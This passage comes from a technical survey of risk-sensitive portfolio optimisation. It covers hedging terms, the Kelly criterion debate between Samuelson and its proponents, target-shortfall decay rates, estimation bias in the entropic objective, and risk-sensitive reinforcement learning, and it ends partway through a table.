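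The first part of the bracket gives the myopic portfolio. The second is the hedging term, which contains the covariance σγᵀ between the two kinds of shock. Since φ = pv, the hedging term is zero at p = 0. A Kelly investor therefore ignores future changes in expected returns even when the shocks are correlated. An investor with a negative exponent buys more of an asset that tends to do well when prospects worsen.

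Suppose a stock has a volatility of 20 per cent, and its expected excess return m reverts to 5 per cent at a speed of 0.1 per year, with a volatility of 2 percentage points. Suppose also that shocks to the stock and to m have a correlation of −0.5, so m tends to rise when the price falls. Pham's formula gives the following shares at p = −1.

| Expected excess return today | Myopic share | Hedging term | Total |
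|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 62.5% | 17.9% | 80.4% |
| 10% | 125% | 26.8% | 151.8% |

The investor holds some of the stock even when it offers no excess return, because a fall in its price would probably bring better returns later. In this example, the hedge changes the average holding a good deal but raises the score by only 0.12 percentage points, from 2.87 to 2.99 per cent a year above the safe rate.

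In 2000, Bielecki and colleagues conjectured a hedging term of this kind for their interest-rate model. Their example of a correlation the term would have to account for was the one between the short-term interest rate and medium- or long-term bonds.

### A price that returns to its trend

Hedging has a much larger effect in Fleming and Sheu's model. The logarithm of the stock price always drifts back towards a straight-line trend, so the shock that lowers the price also raises its expected return. Let y be the gap between the log price and its average path, k the speed of return, and m̄ the average expected excess return. The excess return today is m̄ − ky, and Fleming and Sheu's optimal share is

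x = m̄/s² − ky/(s²√(1 − p))

The first term does not depend on the exponent, so with m̄ = 5 per cent, s = 20 per cent and k = 0.1, every investor holds 125 per cent of wealth in the stock when the price is on its average path. When the log price is 0.1 below that path, the excess return is 6 per cent, and the Kelly investor holds 150 per cent. The investor with p = −3 holds 137.5 per cent, although the myopic formula would give 37.5 per cent.

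As p goes to minus infinity, the share approaches a constant 125 per cent instead of zero, because keeping the share at that level incurs no long-run variance penalty. The investor's log wealth is then a steadily growing amount plus 1.25 times the change in the log price. Since the log price stays close to a known trend, the variance of log wealth stops growing, and its asymptotic variance is zero.

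The optimal long-run score is

r + m̄²/(2s²) + k/(2(1 + √(1 − p)))

where r is the safe rate. With r at 2 per cent, this is 7.6 per cent a year at p = 0, 6.8 per cent at p = −3 and 5.1 per cent in the limit of extreme risk aversion. These investors can be so bold because the model rules out permanent shocks to the trend. Adding even small ones would make the asymptotic variance of the constant share positive again.

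The formula also breaks down for exponents below −3, where Fleming and Sheu find that its policy gives an expected utility of minus infinity once the horizon is long enough. The policy buys more as the price falls further below its path, without limit. If the final date arrives before the price recovers, the loss grows with the square of the gap. The gap is normally distributed, so the expectation of W^p can diverge, as the expectation of exp(theta C) did for the linear controller.

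A cap on the position prevents this. Fleming and Sheu prove that, with a high enough cap, the long-run score is as close as desired to the value in the formula. But if an investor with an exponent below −3 instead fixes a long horizon first and then raises the cap, the score falls without bound.

### Infinite utility at positive exponents

With constant expected returns, every exponent below 1 gives a finite score. Moving expected returns can lower that limit. For one stock and one factor, Pham reports that the solution exists only for exponents below the smaller of 1 and 1/β. If the factor is the stock's excess return, with volatility γ and speed of reversion k,

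β = 1 − ρ² + (ρ + γ/(ks))²

In the hedging example, γ/(ks) equals 1, so the limit on p is 1 when the correlation is −0.5, 1/2 when it is 0, and 1/3 when it is 0.5.

Without correlation, the investor follows the myopic policy, so the expectation contains exp(p ∫ m²/(2(1 − p)s²) dt). A few paths on which m rises far above its mean contribute enormous amounts to this expectation, because the investor also borrows heavily on them. Mean reversion makes such paths rare, but a larger exponent p gives them more weight, and above one half the added weight more than offsets their rarity. At p = 0.6, expected utility is infinite for any horizon longer than about 36 years.

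Bielecki and colleagues note that Kim and Omberg (1996), in *Dynamic nonmyopic portfolio behavior*, used a Riccati equation to solve a special case with a fixed final date. The 36 years here is the horizon at which the solution of that equation becomes infinite. With negative exponents, the best attainable utility stays finite because the investor can always hold the safe asset.

When the exponent is positive, Pham's long-run equation may have several solutions, so any solution found also needs checking. It is the right one if the factor stays stable under the new probabilities that go with it.

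### A test on US data

Bielecki and colleagues test the method on monthly US data from January 1983 to November 1997, using earlier data for the first estimates. The investor divides 1,000 dollars between a stock index and cash, and updates the estimates and the portfolio every month. One version of the strategy uses no factors, another uses the short-term interest rate, and a third adds a long-term bond rate and the dividend yield. They compare these strategies with portfolios that keep a constant share in stocks.

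The table shows the paper's results for θ = 0 and θ = 10, which correspond to p = 0 and p = −5. The fourth column gives the return at the same volatility, interpolated between the paper's constant-share portfolios.

| Factors | Exponent p | Mean return | Volatility | Constant share, same volatility | Annual turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 29.5% | 27.6% | 29.9% | 89% |
| none | −5 | 16.2% | 13.3% | 17.4% | 85% |
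| short rate | 0 | 28.9% | 27.4% | 29.7% | 123% |
| short rate | −5 | 17.8% | 16.3% | 19.9% | 176% |
| all three | 0 | 28.6% | 20.6% | 23.6% | 485% |
| all three | −5 | 15.0% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 333% |

The strategies that used no factors or only the short rate did worse than keeping a constant share. The three-factor strategy did better than a constant share, by 5 points a year at p = 0 but by only about 0.1 at p = −5. These figures ignore trading costs. Costs of about 1 per cent of each dollar traded would eliminate the advantage at p = 0, and costs of about 0.04 per cent would eliminate it at p = −5.

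The three factors explained only 3.8 per cent of the variance in the next month's stock return (an R-squared of 0.038). A Kelly investor who knew that the regression was exactly right, and could take any position, would still gain roughly 2 per cent a month in log growth from it. But in the test, the three-factor Kelly strategy turned 1,000 dollars into 31,550, against 28,145 for a constant share of 200 per cent, an advantage of only 0.8 per cent a year.

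Part of the shortfall arises because the paper limited the stock share to between 0 and 200 per cent. The Kelly strategy without factors has a volatility of 27.6 per cent, close to that of a constant 200 per cent stock share, so the cap must have applied most of the time. The rows for p = 0 therefore describe a capped investor, not a true Kelly investor. Errors in the estimated coefficients probably account for much of the remaining shortfall.

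The three-factor strategy also breaks one of the model's assumptions, because surprises in the dividend yield are highly correlated with surprises in stock returns. A fall in prices raises the yield. The myopic formula is therefore not optimal at negative exponents, and the paper left out the hedging term.

Fifteen years of returns are too few to show whether the forecasts were useful. With a volatility of 20.6 per cent, the standard error of a strategy's mean return over this period is about 5.3 percentage points, as large as the three-factor strategy's advantage. Comparing two strategies that both hold stocks is more precise, but the published averages do not show by how much. Stocks also had unusually high returns in these years, which favored strategies that held a lot of them.

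A second test on Australian data gave mixed results. When short sales and borrowing were ruled out, the three-factor strategy beat the one without factors at θ = 10, with a higher return and lower volatility. At θ = 0, it had a lower return and higher volatility. Bielecki and colleagues conclude from the US test that it remains unclear whether factor strategies beat conventional ones, especially after transaction costs.

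### Benchmarks and jumps

Davis and Lleo applied the change of probabilities to the benchmark problem, where the exponent measures the manager's attitude to active risk, the risk of departing from the benchmark. The shift in the factors' drift depends only on the difference between the manager's portfolio and the benchmark in their exposures to shocks, so it is zero for a manager who copies the benchmark exactly.

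Deshpande and Jacka turn this into a game in which the market chooses the benchmark's exposure to shocks to minimize the manager's score, while the benchmark's expected return stays fixed. Without factors, their reward function implies that a manager with an exponent p between −1 and 0 should hold a fraction 1 + p of the Kelly portfolio. At p = −½ this is half of Kelly, compared with two thirds when there is no benchmark. The market's best reply is a benchmark that moves opposite to the fund. Below p = −1 the game has no finite value, because the market can lower the score without limit by making the benchmark more volatile.

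The method still works if asset prices can jump, provided that the factors move continuously. The reweighting changes how often jumps occur, but the remaining control problem contains neither jumps nor wealth. The investor with p = −1 held 53 per cent in the asset that halves in price once every twenty years on average. This investor loses 26.5 per cent of their wealth in each crash, so under the new probabilities crashes occur 1/0.735 times as often, or about once every fifteen years. *Risk-sensitive investment in a finite-factor model* also requires that no jump can wipe out the investor, which for this asset means a share below 200 per cent.

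### Transaction costs

Trading costs make the best portfolio depend on the current one, even if expected returns never change. *Long-Run Risk-Sensitive Portfolio Optimisation with Proportional Transaction Costs* (Jelito and Stettner, 2026) studies this problem for assets whose returns are independent over time. The investor pays a percentage of every purchase and sale, cannot sell short, and can trade only at random moments.

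Price changes between trading opportunities shift the portfolio's weights, which now take the role the factors had before. At each opportunity, the investor compares the cost of moving to new weights with the certainty equivalent of the growth that follows, including the value of the weights at the next opportunity.

Earlier work on negative exponents had to assume that returns mix the weights well enough that the starting portfolio eventually no longer matters. Jelito and Stettner solve the equation for the optimal policy without that assumption. Their proof relies on the investor always being able to pay to switch to any other portfolio, so the values of any two sets of starting weights can differ by at most the cost of switching. In their example, which charges 0.05 per cent on each purchase and sale, that cost is at most about 0.1 per cent of wealth.

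As the exponent approaches zero from below, the optimal score converges to the Kelly investor's growth rate after costs, and the Kelly policy for the problem with costs becomes nearly optimal for the risk-averse investor. An investor whose exponent is slightly below zero can therefore solve the simpler Kelly problem and lose little. The optimal trades also converge under further conditions, which ensure that every asset is worth holding.

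## Does a long horizon determine the right exponent?

In every problem so far, the decision-maker has chosen the exponent. Some advocates of the Kelly strategy argue that a long-term investor has no real choice of exponent, because given enough time the investor with p = 0 ends up richer than almost everyone else. Samuelson spent more than forty years arguing against that conclusion.

### Why the Kelly investor ends up ahead

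Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and face returns that are independent and identically distributed across periods. One follows the Kelly strategy and the other invests a different constant share of wealth. The logarithm of the ratio of the Kelly investor's wealth to the other's is a sum of independent steps, whose mean is positive because the Kelly strategy has the highest expected log growth. By the law of large numbers, this sum tends to infinity with probability one, and so does the ratio.

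Breiman established the long-run case for the Kelly strategy in 1961 and showed that it is also asymptotically best for reaching a distant goal quickly. Thorp states the long-run result against any "essentially different" strategy, including one that varies its stakes. To qualify as essentially different, a strategy's gap from Kelly in expected log wealth must grow faster than the standard deviation of the difference in log wealth. This condition excludes a strategy that departs from Kelly for ten years and then copies it forever. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988) removes the assumption of independent returns. It shows that maximising expected log return at each stage, given everything known so far, is asymptotically optimal whatever process the market follows.

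None of these theorems sets a timetable. Take the earlier risky asset, with an excess return m of 5 per cent a year and a volatility s of 20 per cent, and compare Kelly with a fraction c of Kelly. The difference in log wealth after T years has mean (m/s)²(1 − c)²T/2 and standard deviation (m/s)(1 − c)√T, so the Kelly investor's lead, in standard deviations, is

(m/s)(1 − c)√T/2

Against half Kelly this is 0.0625√T. The Kelly investor has a 61 per cent chance of being ahead of the half-Kelly investor after 20 years, and it takes about 700 years for that chance to reach 95 per cent. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* likewise finds that the long run can be very long in risky situations, though a moderate number of plays may be enough when risk is low.

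Thorp calculates that a Kelly investor with expected log growth of 10 per cent a year needs 80 years for a 98 per cent chance of beating cash, if the safe rate is zero. He gives 26.7 years for half Kelly, but that figure uses the full Kelly growth rate. At half Kelly's own growth rate of 7.5 per cent, it takes about 36 years.

### Samuelson's reply

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), Samuelson concedes that a Kelly investor will beat him "with odds that go to one", but he denies that this is a reason to adopt the Kelly investor's tastes.

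The main argument dates from 1971 and is available in another reprint, Samuelson (2011), *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*. It concerns an investor with power utility and independent, identically distributed returns. Let R(x) be the factor by which wealth changes in one period when the investor holds a share x in the risky asset. With one period left and wealth w, expected utility is

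E[(wR(x))^p]/p = w^p × E[R(x)^p]/p

Wealth enters only through the positive factor w^p, so the best share, x_p, is the same whether the investor is rich or poor. With two periods left, the last period will multiply expected utility by the constant E[R(x_p)^p], whatever happens in the first. The investor therefore maximises E[R(x)^p]/p again and again chooses x_p. Repeating this step shows that x_p is the best share at every date and for every horizon.

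If the Kelly share is wrong for one period, it is wrong for any number of periods. A longer horizon doesn't make it nearly right either, because J_p adds over independent periods, so the gap between the best score and the Kelly strategy's score grows in proportion to the horizon.

For the investor with p = −1, that gap is 1.56 percentage points a year in the example. The next table shows it alongside the Kelly strategy's growing chance of finishing ahead. The last column gives the fraction of initial wealth that this investor would give up to hold half Kelly instead of Kelly.

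| Horizon | Chance that Kelly beats half Kelly | Sacrifice to avoid Kelly, p = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 52% | 1.6% |
| 20 years | 61% | 27% |
| 100 years | 73% | 79% |
| 1,000 years | 98% | over 99.9999% |

Both columns rise because they measure different things. An investor with p = −1 wants a low average of 1/W, which depends mostly on outcomes where the Kelly portfolio does badly. These outcomes become less likely over time, but their 1/W grows faster than their probability shrinks.

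Samuelson made the same point in a letter that Ziemba reports, using Tom, Dick and Harriet and the stock that either quadruples or loses three quarters of its value. If Dick, the Kelly investor, persuades the other two to hold half their wealth in the stock, as he does, Harriet's certainty equivalent for one period falls from 1.111 to 1 and Tom's falls from 1.5625 to 1.40625, a loss of exactly 10 per cent for each. The loss compounds to 65 per cent after ten periods, and no limit theorem removes it over a longer horizon.

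The argument applies whether utility has no upper bound, as with Tom's exponent of ½, or has one, as with Harriet's −1/W, which never exceeds zero. If utility has a lower bound as well, the result changes, but not in a way that makes Kelly the right choice. For example, the utility W/(1 + W) lies between 0 and 1. Any constant share with positive expected log growth makes wealth tend to infinity and expected utility tend to 1, so infinitely many strategies do as well as Kelly in the limit.

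At any finite horizon, an investor with this kind of utility does best by varying the share. Samuelson finds that the best policy usually takes more risk than Kelly when wealth is low and less when it is high. In the example, relative risk aversion is 2W/(1 + W), which rises from 0 to 2 as wealth grows and passes the Kelly value of 1 at W = 1.

### Mathematics and aims

In his reply to Samuelson, Ziemba accepts that the Kelly strategy maximises expected utility only for logarithmic utility, and that an investor can lose most of their money with it over any horizon, even with favourable bets. He denies that serious proponents ever claimed otherwise. The economist Michael Stutzer suggested to him that Samuelson had been answering a claim or conjecture in a 1959 article by Latané, and that later readers had wrongly extended the criticism to sound results.

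Some proponents made mistakes. In 1977, Vander Weide, Peterson and Maier wrote that the Kelly portfolio maximises the probability of exceeding a given level of wealth in a fixed time, an error that *A Comment on Geometric Mean Portfolios* corrected. One round of the 60/40 bet is a counterexample, because staking everything doubles the gambler's money with probability 0.6, while the Kelly stake of 20 per cent cannot double it.

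The remaining disagreement is about the investor's goal. Markowitz, quoted by Ziemba, defends saying that the Kelly portfolio "does better in the long run" because its owner eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, which is what the phrase ordinarily means. He adds that an investor with a finite life and money to spend need not choose it.

Markowitz also traces the disagreement to which utility function stays fixed as the game gets longer. Samuelson is right if the investor has a fixed utility of final wealth. If they instead have a fixed utility of the achieved growth rate, F_T/T, the Kelly strategy is asymptotically optimal, because the growth rate of each constant-share portfolio converges to its mean and Kelly has the highest mean.

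The second assumption makes the exponent approach zero as the horizon grows, as it did for the investor who penalised the variance of the average growth rate. With utility −exp(−g) for a growth rate g, the exponent is −1/T. In the constant-coefficient problem, this investor holds half Kelly for a one-year horizon and 95 per cent of Kelly for a twenty-year horizon. Someone with these tastes should move towards Kelly as the horizon lengthens, but a long horizon is not evidence that an investor has them. Samuelson calls the related criterion of maximising expected average compound return arbitrary.

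In practice the two sides were closer than their dispute suggests. To Ziemba, Samuelson's letters seemed to imply that half Kelly, which corresponds to the utility −1/W, explained the data better than log utility. Ziemba agrees that half Kelly is much safer, though wealth grows more slowly. In his own futures trading he used about 25 per cent of Kelly in the 1980s and later about 15 per cent, which correspond to exponents of −3 and −5.7. He attributes this caution partly to trading costs, margin requirements and uncertainty about the odds, so the exponents do not reflect only a preference for safety.

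*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* revives the argument from growth in a different form, through an experiment. It reports that people behaved roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and roughly linear utility when gains and losses were added to it. In both cases they were close to p = 0, if F is the quantity that accumulates, which is log wealth in the first case and wealth in the second. This is evidence about how the participants chose, so it does not contradict Samuelson, whose argument is about what follows from tastes an investor already has.

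### From a target growth rate to an exponent

Stutzer proposed another way to derive an exponent from the long run. The investor names a target growth rate and tries to minimize the probability of falling short of it. Pham develops the idea for continuous trading and calls the criterion objective because it requires no utility function.

Let F_T be log wealth relative to the safe asset, and let L be the target for F_T/T. If a portfolio's expected excess growth is above L, its probability of falling short tends to zero, so we can't rank such portfolios by the limit alone. But these probabilities shrink at different rates. Each typically behaves like exp(−DT) for large T, apart from factors that change more slowly, and the best portfolio has the highest decay rate D.

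The risk-sensitive objective enters through a simple inequality. For any negative p, the quantity exp(p(F_T − LT)) is at least 1 when F_T is at or below LT, and it is positive otherwise. Its expectation is therefore at least the probability of a shortfall:

P(F_T ≤ LT) ≤ E[exp(p(F_T − LT))] = exp(−|p|(j_p − L)T)

where j_p is the risk-sensitive score per unit of time. Every negative exponent thus guarantees a decay rate of at least |p|(j_p − L). Under suitable conditions, the Gärtner–Ellis theorem from large deviations theory shows that the best of these guarantees is the true decay rate.

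To find the best portfolio, the investor first maximises j_p for each negative exponent p and then chooses the exponent with the largest value of |p|(j_p − L). Mathematicians call this a duality because it replaces a problem about probabilities with a family of risk-sensitive problems. The target determines which exponent is chosen, and therefore the level of relative risk aversion.

The constant-coefficient case has an explicit answer. Let G = m²/(2s²) be the Kelly strategy's excess growth, and let the target L lie between 0 and G. The best score above the safe rate is G/(1 − p). Writing a for 1 − p, the decay rate to maximise is

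(a − 1)(G/a − L) = G + L − G/a − aL

Its derivative, G/a² − L, is zero at a = √(G/L). Hence

1 − p = √(G/L)

D = (√G − √L)²

If the target is a quarter of the Kelly growth, then 1 − p = 2, so p = −1 and the investor holds half Kelly. In the example, G is 3.125 per cent a year, which gives the following exponents and probabilities.

| Target above safe rate | Target as share of G | Exponent p | Decay rate D | Shortfall chance, 20 years | Shortfall chance, 100 years |
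|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 1/25 | −4 | 2.00% | 19% | 2% |
| 0.35% | 1/9 | −2 | 1.39% | 23% | 5% |
| 0.78% | 1/4 | −1 | 0.78% | 29% | 11% |
| 1.39% | 4/9 | −0.5 | 0.35% | 35% | 20% |
| 2.53% | 0.81 | −0.11 | 0.03% | 46% | 40% |

The decay rate alone gives a poor estimate of these probabilities. At p = −1 and 100 years, exp(−DT) is 0.46, while the true probability is 0.11. When log wealth is normal, the portfolio in each row still has the lowest shortfall probability of any constant share at every horizon, because it maximises the number of standard deviations by which expected growth exceeds the target.

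As the target approaches the safe rate, the exponent goes to minus infinity. An investor with a target below the safe rate can hold the safe asset and never fall short. As the target approaches G, the exponent goes to zero. Above G, no constant share drives the shortfall probability to zero, so Pham instead looks for the portfolio under which the probability of success shrinks most slowly.

The formula for the exponent is the same for these ambitious targets, but p is positive. A target of 4G gives p = ½ and twice the Kelly share. That portfolio has zero expected excess growth, but its success probability decays more slowly, at rate G compared with 9G/4 for Kelly. Someone who needs an exceptional result therefore has a reason to bet more than Kelly.

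### How the result depends on the model

The optimal share is c = √(L/G) times the Kelly share, which simplifies to

x = √(2L)/s

The excess return cancels out, so a fixed target has the same effect as the fixed volatility ceiling discussed earlier, with the ceiling at √(2L). If the excess return doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, an investor with a target of 0.78 per cent above the safe rate still holds 62.5 per cent in the risky asset, but the implied exponent falls from −1 to −3.

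The implied exponent also depends on how prices move. Pham applies the duality to models with moving factors, including the one in which a stock's log price returns to a trend. In that model, a target halfway between the growth available without long-run risk and Kelly growth gives p = −3, compared with p = −0.41 when the coefficients are constant.

For a given portfolio, the two-term formula shows where the variance enters. Let g be expected growth and v the asymptotic variance, and suppose the target is slightly below g. Then j_p is approximately g + (p/2)v, and the exponent that maximises |p|(j_p − L) gives

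|p| = (g − L)/v

D = (g − L)²/(2v)

The earlier gamble with a rare, large loss shows that this approximation can mislead when the target is too far from g. For a target of zero, the approximation gives p = −0.77 and a decay rate of 0.0027 per round, while the exact values are −0.40 and 0.0017. After 1,000 rounds, the gambler has a 1.9 per cent chance of having lost money, compared with 1.0 per cent under the log-normal approximation that Merton and Samuelson criticised in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*.

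An investor may also doubt the model. Knispel (2012), in *Asymptotics of Robust Utility Maximization*, considers a set of models with different expected returns and maximises the worst-case probability of beating a target. The duality still holds, but the worst-case growth of expected power utility replaces the ordinary growth. Knispel treats exponents between 0 and 1, the range for ambitious targets.

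### Beating Kelly or falling below the safe rate

Bielecki and Pliska use decay rates to argue for a particular exponent. Assuming constant coefficients, they compare the chance that a portfolio's growth exceeds the Kelly strategy's expected growth with the chance that it falls below the safe rate, and look for the portfolio with the best ratio over a long horizon.

With a = 1 − p, the portfolio has expected excess growth G(2a − 1)/a² and variance 2G/a² per unit of time. Log wealth is normal, so each probability decays at a rate equal to the squared distance from expected growth to the threshold, divided by twice the variance. For falling below the safe rate, this is

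G(2a − 1)²/(4a²)

and for beating Kelly growth it is

G(a − 1)⁴/(4a²)

The ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure grows at a rate equal to the first expression minus the second. Since (2a − 1)² − (a − 1)⁴ = a²(4a − a² − 2), that rate is

R = (G/4)(4a − a² − 2)

R is highest at a = 2, which is p = −1, or θ = 2 in Bielecki and Pliska's notation. Its value there is G/2, twice its value for the Kelly strategy. Their printed formula has the wrong constant. It has (μ₁ − r)²/4, but the calculation gives (μ₁ − r)²/(8σ²), where μ₁ − r and σ are their notation for m and s. The error changes the size of R but not the exponent at which it peaks.

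The result holds only to exponential order. In the example, the ratio of the chance of beating Kelly growth to the chance of falling below the safe rate is highest at about p = −0.6 for a 20-year horizon and about p = −0.75 for a century. At 20 years, these chances are 39 and 20 per cent for an investor with p = −1, and 50 and 29 per cent for the Kelly investor, so the ratio is only slightly higher at p = −1 (1.9, compared with 1.7).

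The answer also depends on the thresholds. Suppose success means excess growth above hG instead of G, while failure still means falling below the safe rate. The same calculation gives

R = (hG/4)(4a − ha² − 2)

in the range that contains the maximum, and the best exponent is p = 1 − 2/h. An investor who counts half of Kelly growth as success should use p = −3. One who counts only twice Kelly growth as success should use p = 0, the Kelly strategy itself. Bielecki and Pliska present their result as a further reason to prefer the risk-sensitive criterion to log utility, but the preference for p = −1 comes from choosing h = 1.

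### Choosing a target instead of an exponent

Pham's criterion doesn't use a utility function, but an investor must still justify the target, because choosing it sets how much risk to take, just as choosing an exponent does. Two people with the same beliefs and unlimited horizon can choose different targets and hold different portfolios without either making a mathematical mistake.

A target can still be easier to justify than an exponent. Suppose a pension fund must earn 1 percentage point a year above the safe rate to meet its promises. In the example, this target gives 1 − p = √3.125, or p = −0.77, and a risky share of 71 per cent. The trustees can justify the target by pointing to the fund's promises, but they may find it hard to defend a relative risk aversion of 1.77 directly.

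They should also ask whether they want to minimise the probability of a shortfall, because it ignores the size of the shortfall. The investor with 100,000 dollars, a safe rate of 2 per cent and a target 0.78 percentage points above it needs about 174,000 dollars after twenty years, and half Kelly misses that target 29 per cent of the time. The investor could instead trade continually to replicate a bet that pays 174,000 dollars in favourable outcomes and nothing in the rest. The best choice of favourable outcomes reduces the chance of missing the target to 1.5 per cent, but the investor then loses everything in a miss.

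If the investor redesigns this bet for each longer horizon, its shortfall probability decays at the same rate as half Kelly's. The long-run criterion therefore gives the same score to a policy that may miss the target by a few thousand dollars and one that may leave nothing. Power utility with p = −1 rules out the all-or-nothing bet, because any chance of zero wealth makes the bet's score minus infinity.

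## Can the objective be estimated and learned from data?

All the scores so far came from a known distribution. An investor or engineer who has only a sample of rewards F₁, …, F_n can replace the expectation with an average:

Ĵ_p = (1/p) log[(exp(pF₁) + … + exp(pF_n))/n]

This estimate converges to J_p, but how fast depends on the relative variance of exp(pF), meaning its variance divided by the square of its mean. If F is normal with variance v, the relative variance is

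exp(p²v) − 1

and the standard error of Ĵ_p is roughly the square root of this figure divided by |p|√n.

For a portfolio with 20 per cent volatility held for 30 years, v is 1.2. At p = −3 the relative variance is about 49,000, so it takes 4.9 million independent 30-year histories to estimate the average of exp(pF) to within 10 per cent. An error of that size changes the score by 0.033, or 0.11 percentage points of growth a year. At p = −1, about 2,100 histories give the same accuracy in the score.

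The sample has to be so large because rare bad outcomes lower the score. At p = −3, half of the expectation comes from histories in which log wealth ends at least 3.3 standard deviations below its mean. Only about one history in 2,000 is that bad, and a simulation of 200 histories has a 90 per cent chance of containing none.

### Why small samples look too safe

The earlier rare-loss gamble, which adds 0.01 to log wealth with probability 0.999 and otherwise subtracts 3, has an exact score of −0.0091 at p = −1. A sample of 100 plays has a 90 per cent chance of containing no loss, in which case the estimate is 0.01, which is too high and makes the gamble look riskless. A single loss in the sample brings the estimate down to −0.166, which is much too low.

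When p is negative, the estimate Ĵ_p is too high on average. The logarithm is concave, so the expected log of an average is below the log of the expected average, and dividing by a negative p reverses the inequality. *Beyond Expectation* proves that this upward bias is present at every sample size and is approximately the relative variance divided by 2|p|n in large samples. With one observation, Ĵ_p equals F₁ whatever the exponent, so the estimate reflects no risk aversion. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) finds that, for rewards between 0 and 1, both the bias and the variance of the estimate shrink in proportion to 1/n, but the constant of proportionality rises steeply with risk aversion.

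An insurance example in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) shows how steeply the relative variance of exp(theta × loss) can rise with theta. In the cost convention, the lowest premium an insurer will accept for a random loss is (1/theta) log E[exp(theta × loss)]. Here the expectation is (1 − 0.24 theta)^(−10), so the premium rises from 2.40 at theta = 0 to 2.74 at theta = 1 and 3.27 at theta = 2. Over the same range, the relative variance rises much faster, from 1.9 at theta = 1 to 44 at theta = 1.5 and about 200 million at theta = 2. The paper fits a distribution that allows for the tail missing from the sample, so that the estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low.

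The two-term formula needs only the sample mean and variance. In the 30-year example at p = −3, it is as accurate with about 6,900 histories as the plain estimate is with 4.9 million, but the formula is exact in that example only because log wealth is normal. In the rare-loss example, its standard error is 2.5 times smaller than the plain estimate's, but with more data it converges to 0.0025, while the true value is negative.

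If returns are independent from year to year, the investor can more safely reduce the data needed by estimating J_p for one year and multiplying by 30, because J_p adds over independent periods. This takes about 39,000 annual returns instead of 4.9 million 30-year histories. Observing prices more often reduces the requirement only to about 32,000 years, because nearly all the remaining error is in the estimate of the average growth rate.

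### Errors in the expected return

The earlier risky asset has an excess return m of 5 per cent a year and a volatility s of 20 per cent, so its true Kelly share is 125 per cent. An investor who estimates m at 10 per cent calculates a Kelly share of 250 per cent, twice the true one, and holding that much reduces expected growth to the safe rate. An investor who holds half of the estimated share happens to hold the correct amount.

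Holding a share x instead of the true Kelly share x* lowers expected growth by s²(x − x*)²/2 a year, so overestimates and underestimates both reduce growth. With N years of data, the estimate of m has a standard error of s/√N, and an investor who holds the estimated Kelly share loses 1/(2N) of growth a year on average, whatever the volatility. Holding a fraction c of that share reduces the loss from estimation error to c²/(2N), but the investor also gives up some growth by aiming below Kelly.

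The table shows expected growth above the safe rate, in percentage points a year, averaged over the estimates that the data might produce.

| Years of data | Standard error of m | Kelly | Half Kelly | Best fraction c | Growth at best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 points | −6.88 | −0.16 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 4.5 points | 0.63 | 1.72 | 0.56 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 2.63 | 2.22 | 0.86 | 2.69 |
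| unlimited | 0 | 3.13 | 2.34 | 1 | 3.13 |

The best fraction of the estimated Kelly share to hold is m²/(m² + s²/N). This fraction maximises expected growth with no penalty for variance, so even an investor with p = 0 and 20 years of data should hold only about 56 per cent of the estimated Kelly share. A negative exponent reduces the holding further. If an investor with p = −1 averages the score over possible estimates in the same way, the two reductions multiply, giving 0.5 × 0.56, or 28 per cent of the estimated Kelly share. No one can calculate the best fraction exactly, because it depends on the true m.

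### Replacing the exponential with squared fluctuations

In reinforcement learning, a program usually updates its estimate of a state's value after each step, using the reward it received and the estimated value of the next state. For a risk-neutral objective, one observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of the average over possible next states. With a nonzero exponent, the multiplicative recursion puts this averaging inside a logarithm, so an estimate from a single observation is biased.

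Jia (2026), in *Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty*, first circulated in 2024, avoids the problem for systems that move continuously. Let V be the score still to come, given the current state and time, and let Y be the reward collected so far plus V. The definition of J_p implies that E[exp(pΔY)] = 1 over any short step, where ΔY is the change in Y. Expanding the exponential gives

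E[ΔY] + (p/2)E[(ΔY)²] ≈ 0

and the higher terms become negligible as the steps shrink. Adding up the steps to the final date T gives

J_p = E[F + (p/2)⟨V⟩_T]

where ⟨V⟩_T, the quadratic variation, is the sum of the squared changes in V over ever shorter steps. Unlike the two-term formula, this is exact at every exponent for which the expectations are well behaved, because the penalty applies to V at each moment instead of to the final total. For an investor with a constant share x, ⟨V⟩_T is x²s²T, which gives the familiar variance penalty. The formula fails if prices can jump, since the higher terms then remain.

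A program can add p/2 times the squared change in its value estimate to a risk-neutral learning rule, without computing any exponentials. Jia tests this on an investor with p = −1 who doesn't know that the stock has an expected return of 10 per cent and a volatility of 30 per cent. The safe rate is 2 per cent, so the best fraction of wealth to hold in the stock is 44 per cent. Over 100,000 simulated one-year episodes, the squared error in the learned fraction falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of episodes.

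This result does not give investors a practical method. The program explores by choosing portfolios at random, and a parameter called the temperature sets how widely they vary. At a temperature of 1, one of three that Jia tries, the share of wealth that the optimal randomised policy puts in the stock has a standard deviation of 236 percentage points, which lowers the score by 0.5 a year. The method needs this exploration because it uses no model of the market, but an investor can observe a stock's returns without owning it. Even if an investor made full use of 20 years of prices, the estimated share would have a standard error of 37 percentage points.

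Jia also shows that policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy in the direction that seems to improve its score, are harder to adapt, because the correct gradient contains an additional term that the program cannot compute directly from its observations. In one example, the reward is the final value of a noisy quantity, and the policy pulls that quantity towards zero with strength k. If the quantity starts at zero, k = 1, the horizon is 1 and p = −1, a stronger pull would raise the score by 0.149 per unit of k, because it reduces the variance. Without the additional term, the computed gradient is zero, so the program would leave k unchanged.

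A negative exponent can also help a program whose goal is risk-neutral. In another simulation, Jia's program seeks the policy with the highest average reward for controlling a linear system, learning from a fixed record of random actions it did not choose. The table gives the mean squared error in how strongly the learned policy responds to the state, at a temperature of 3.

| Length of record | p = 0 | p = −1 | p = −2 | p = −10 | p = −20 |
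|---|---|---|---|---|---|
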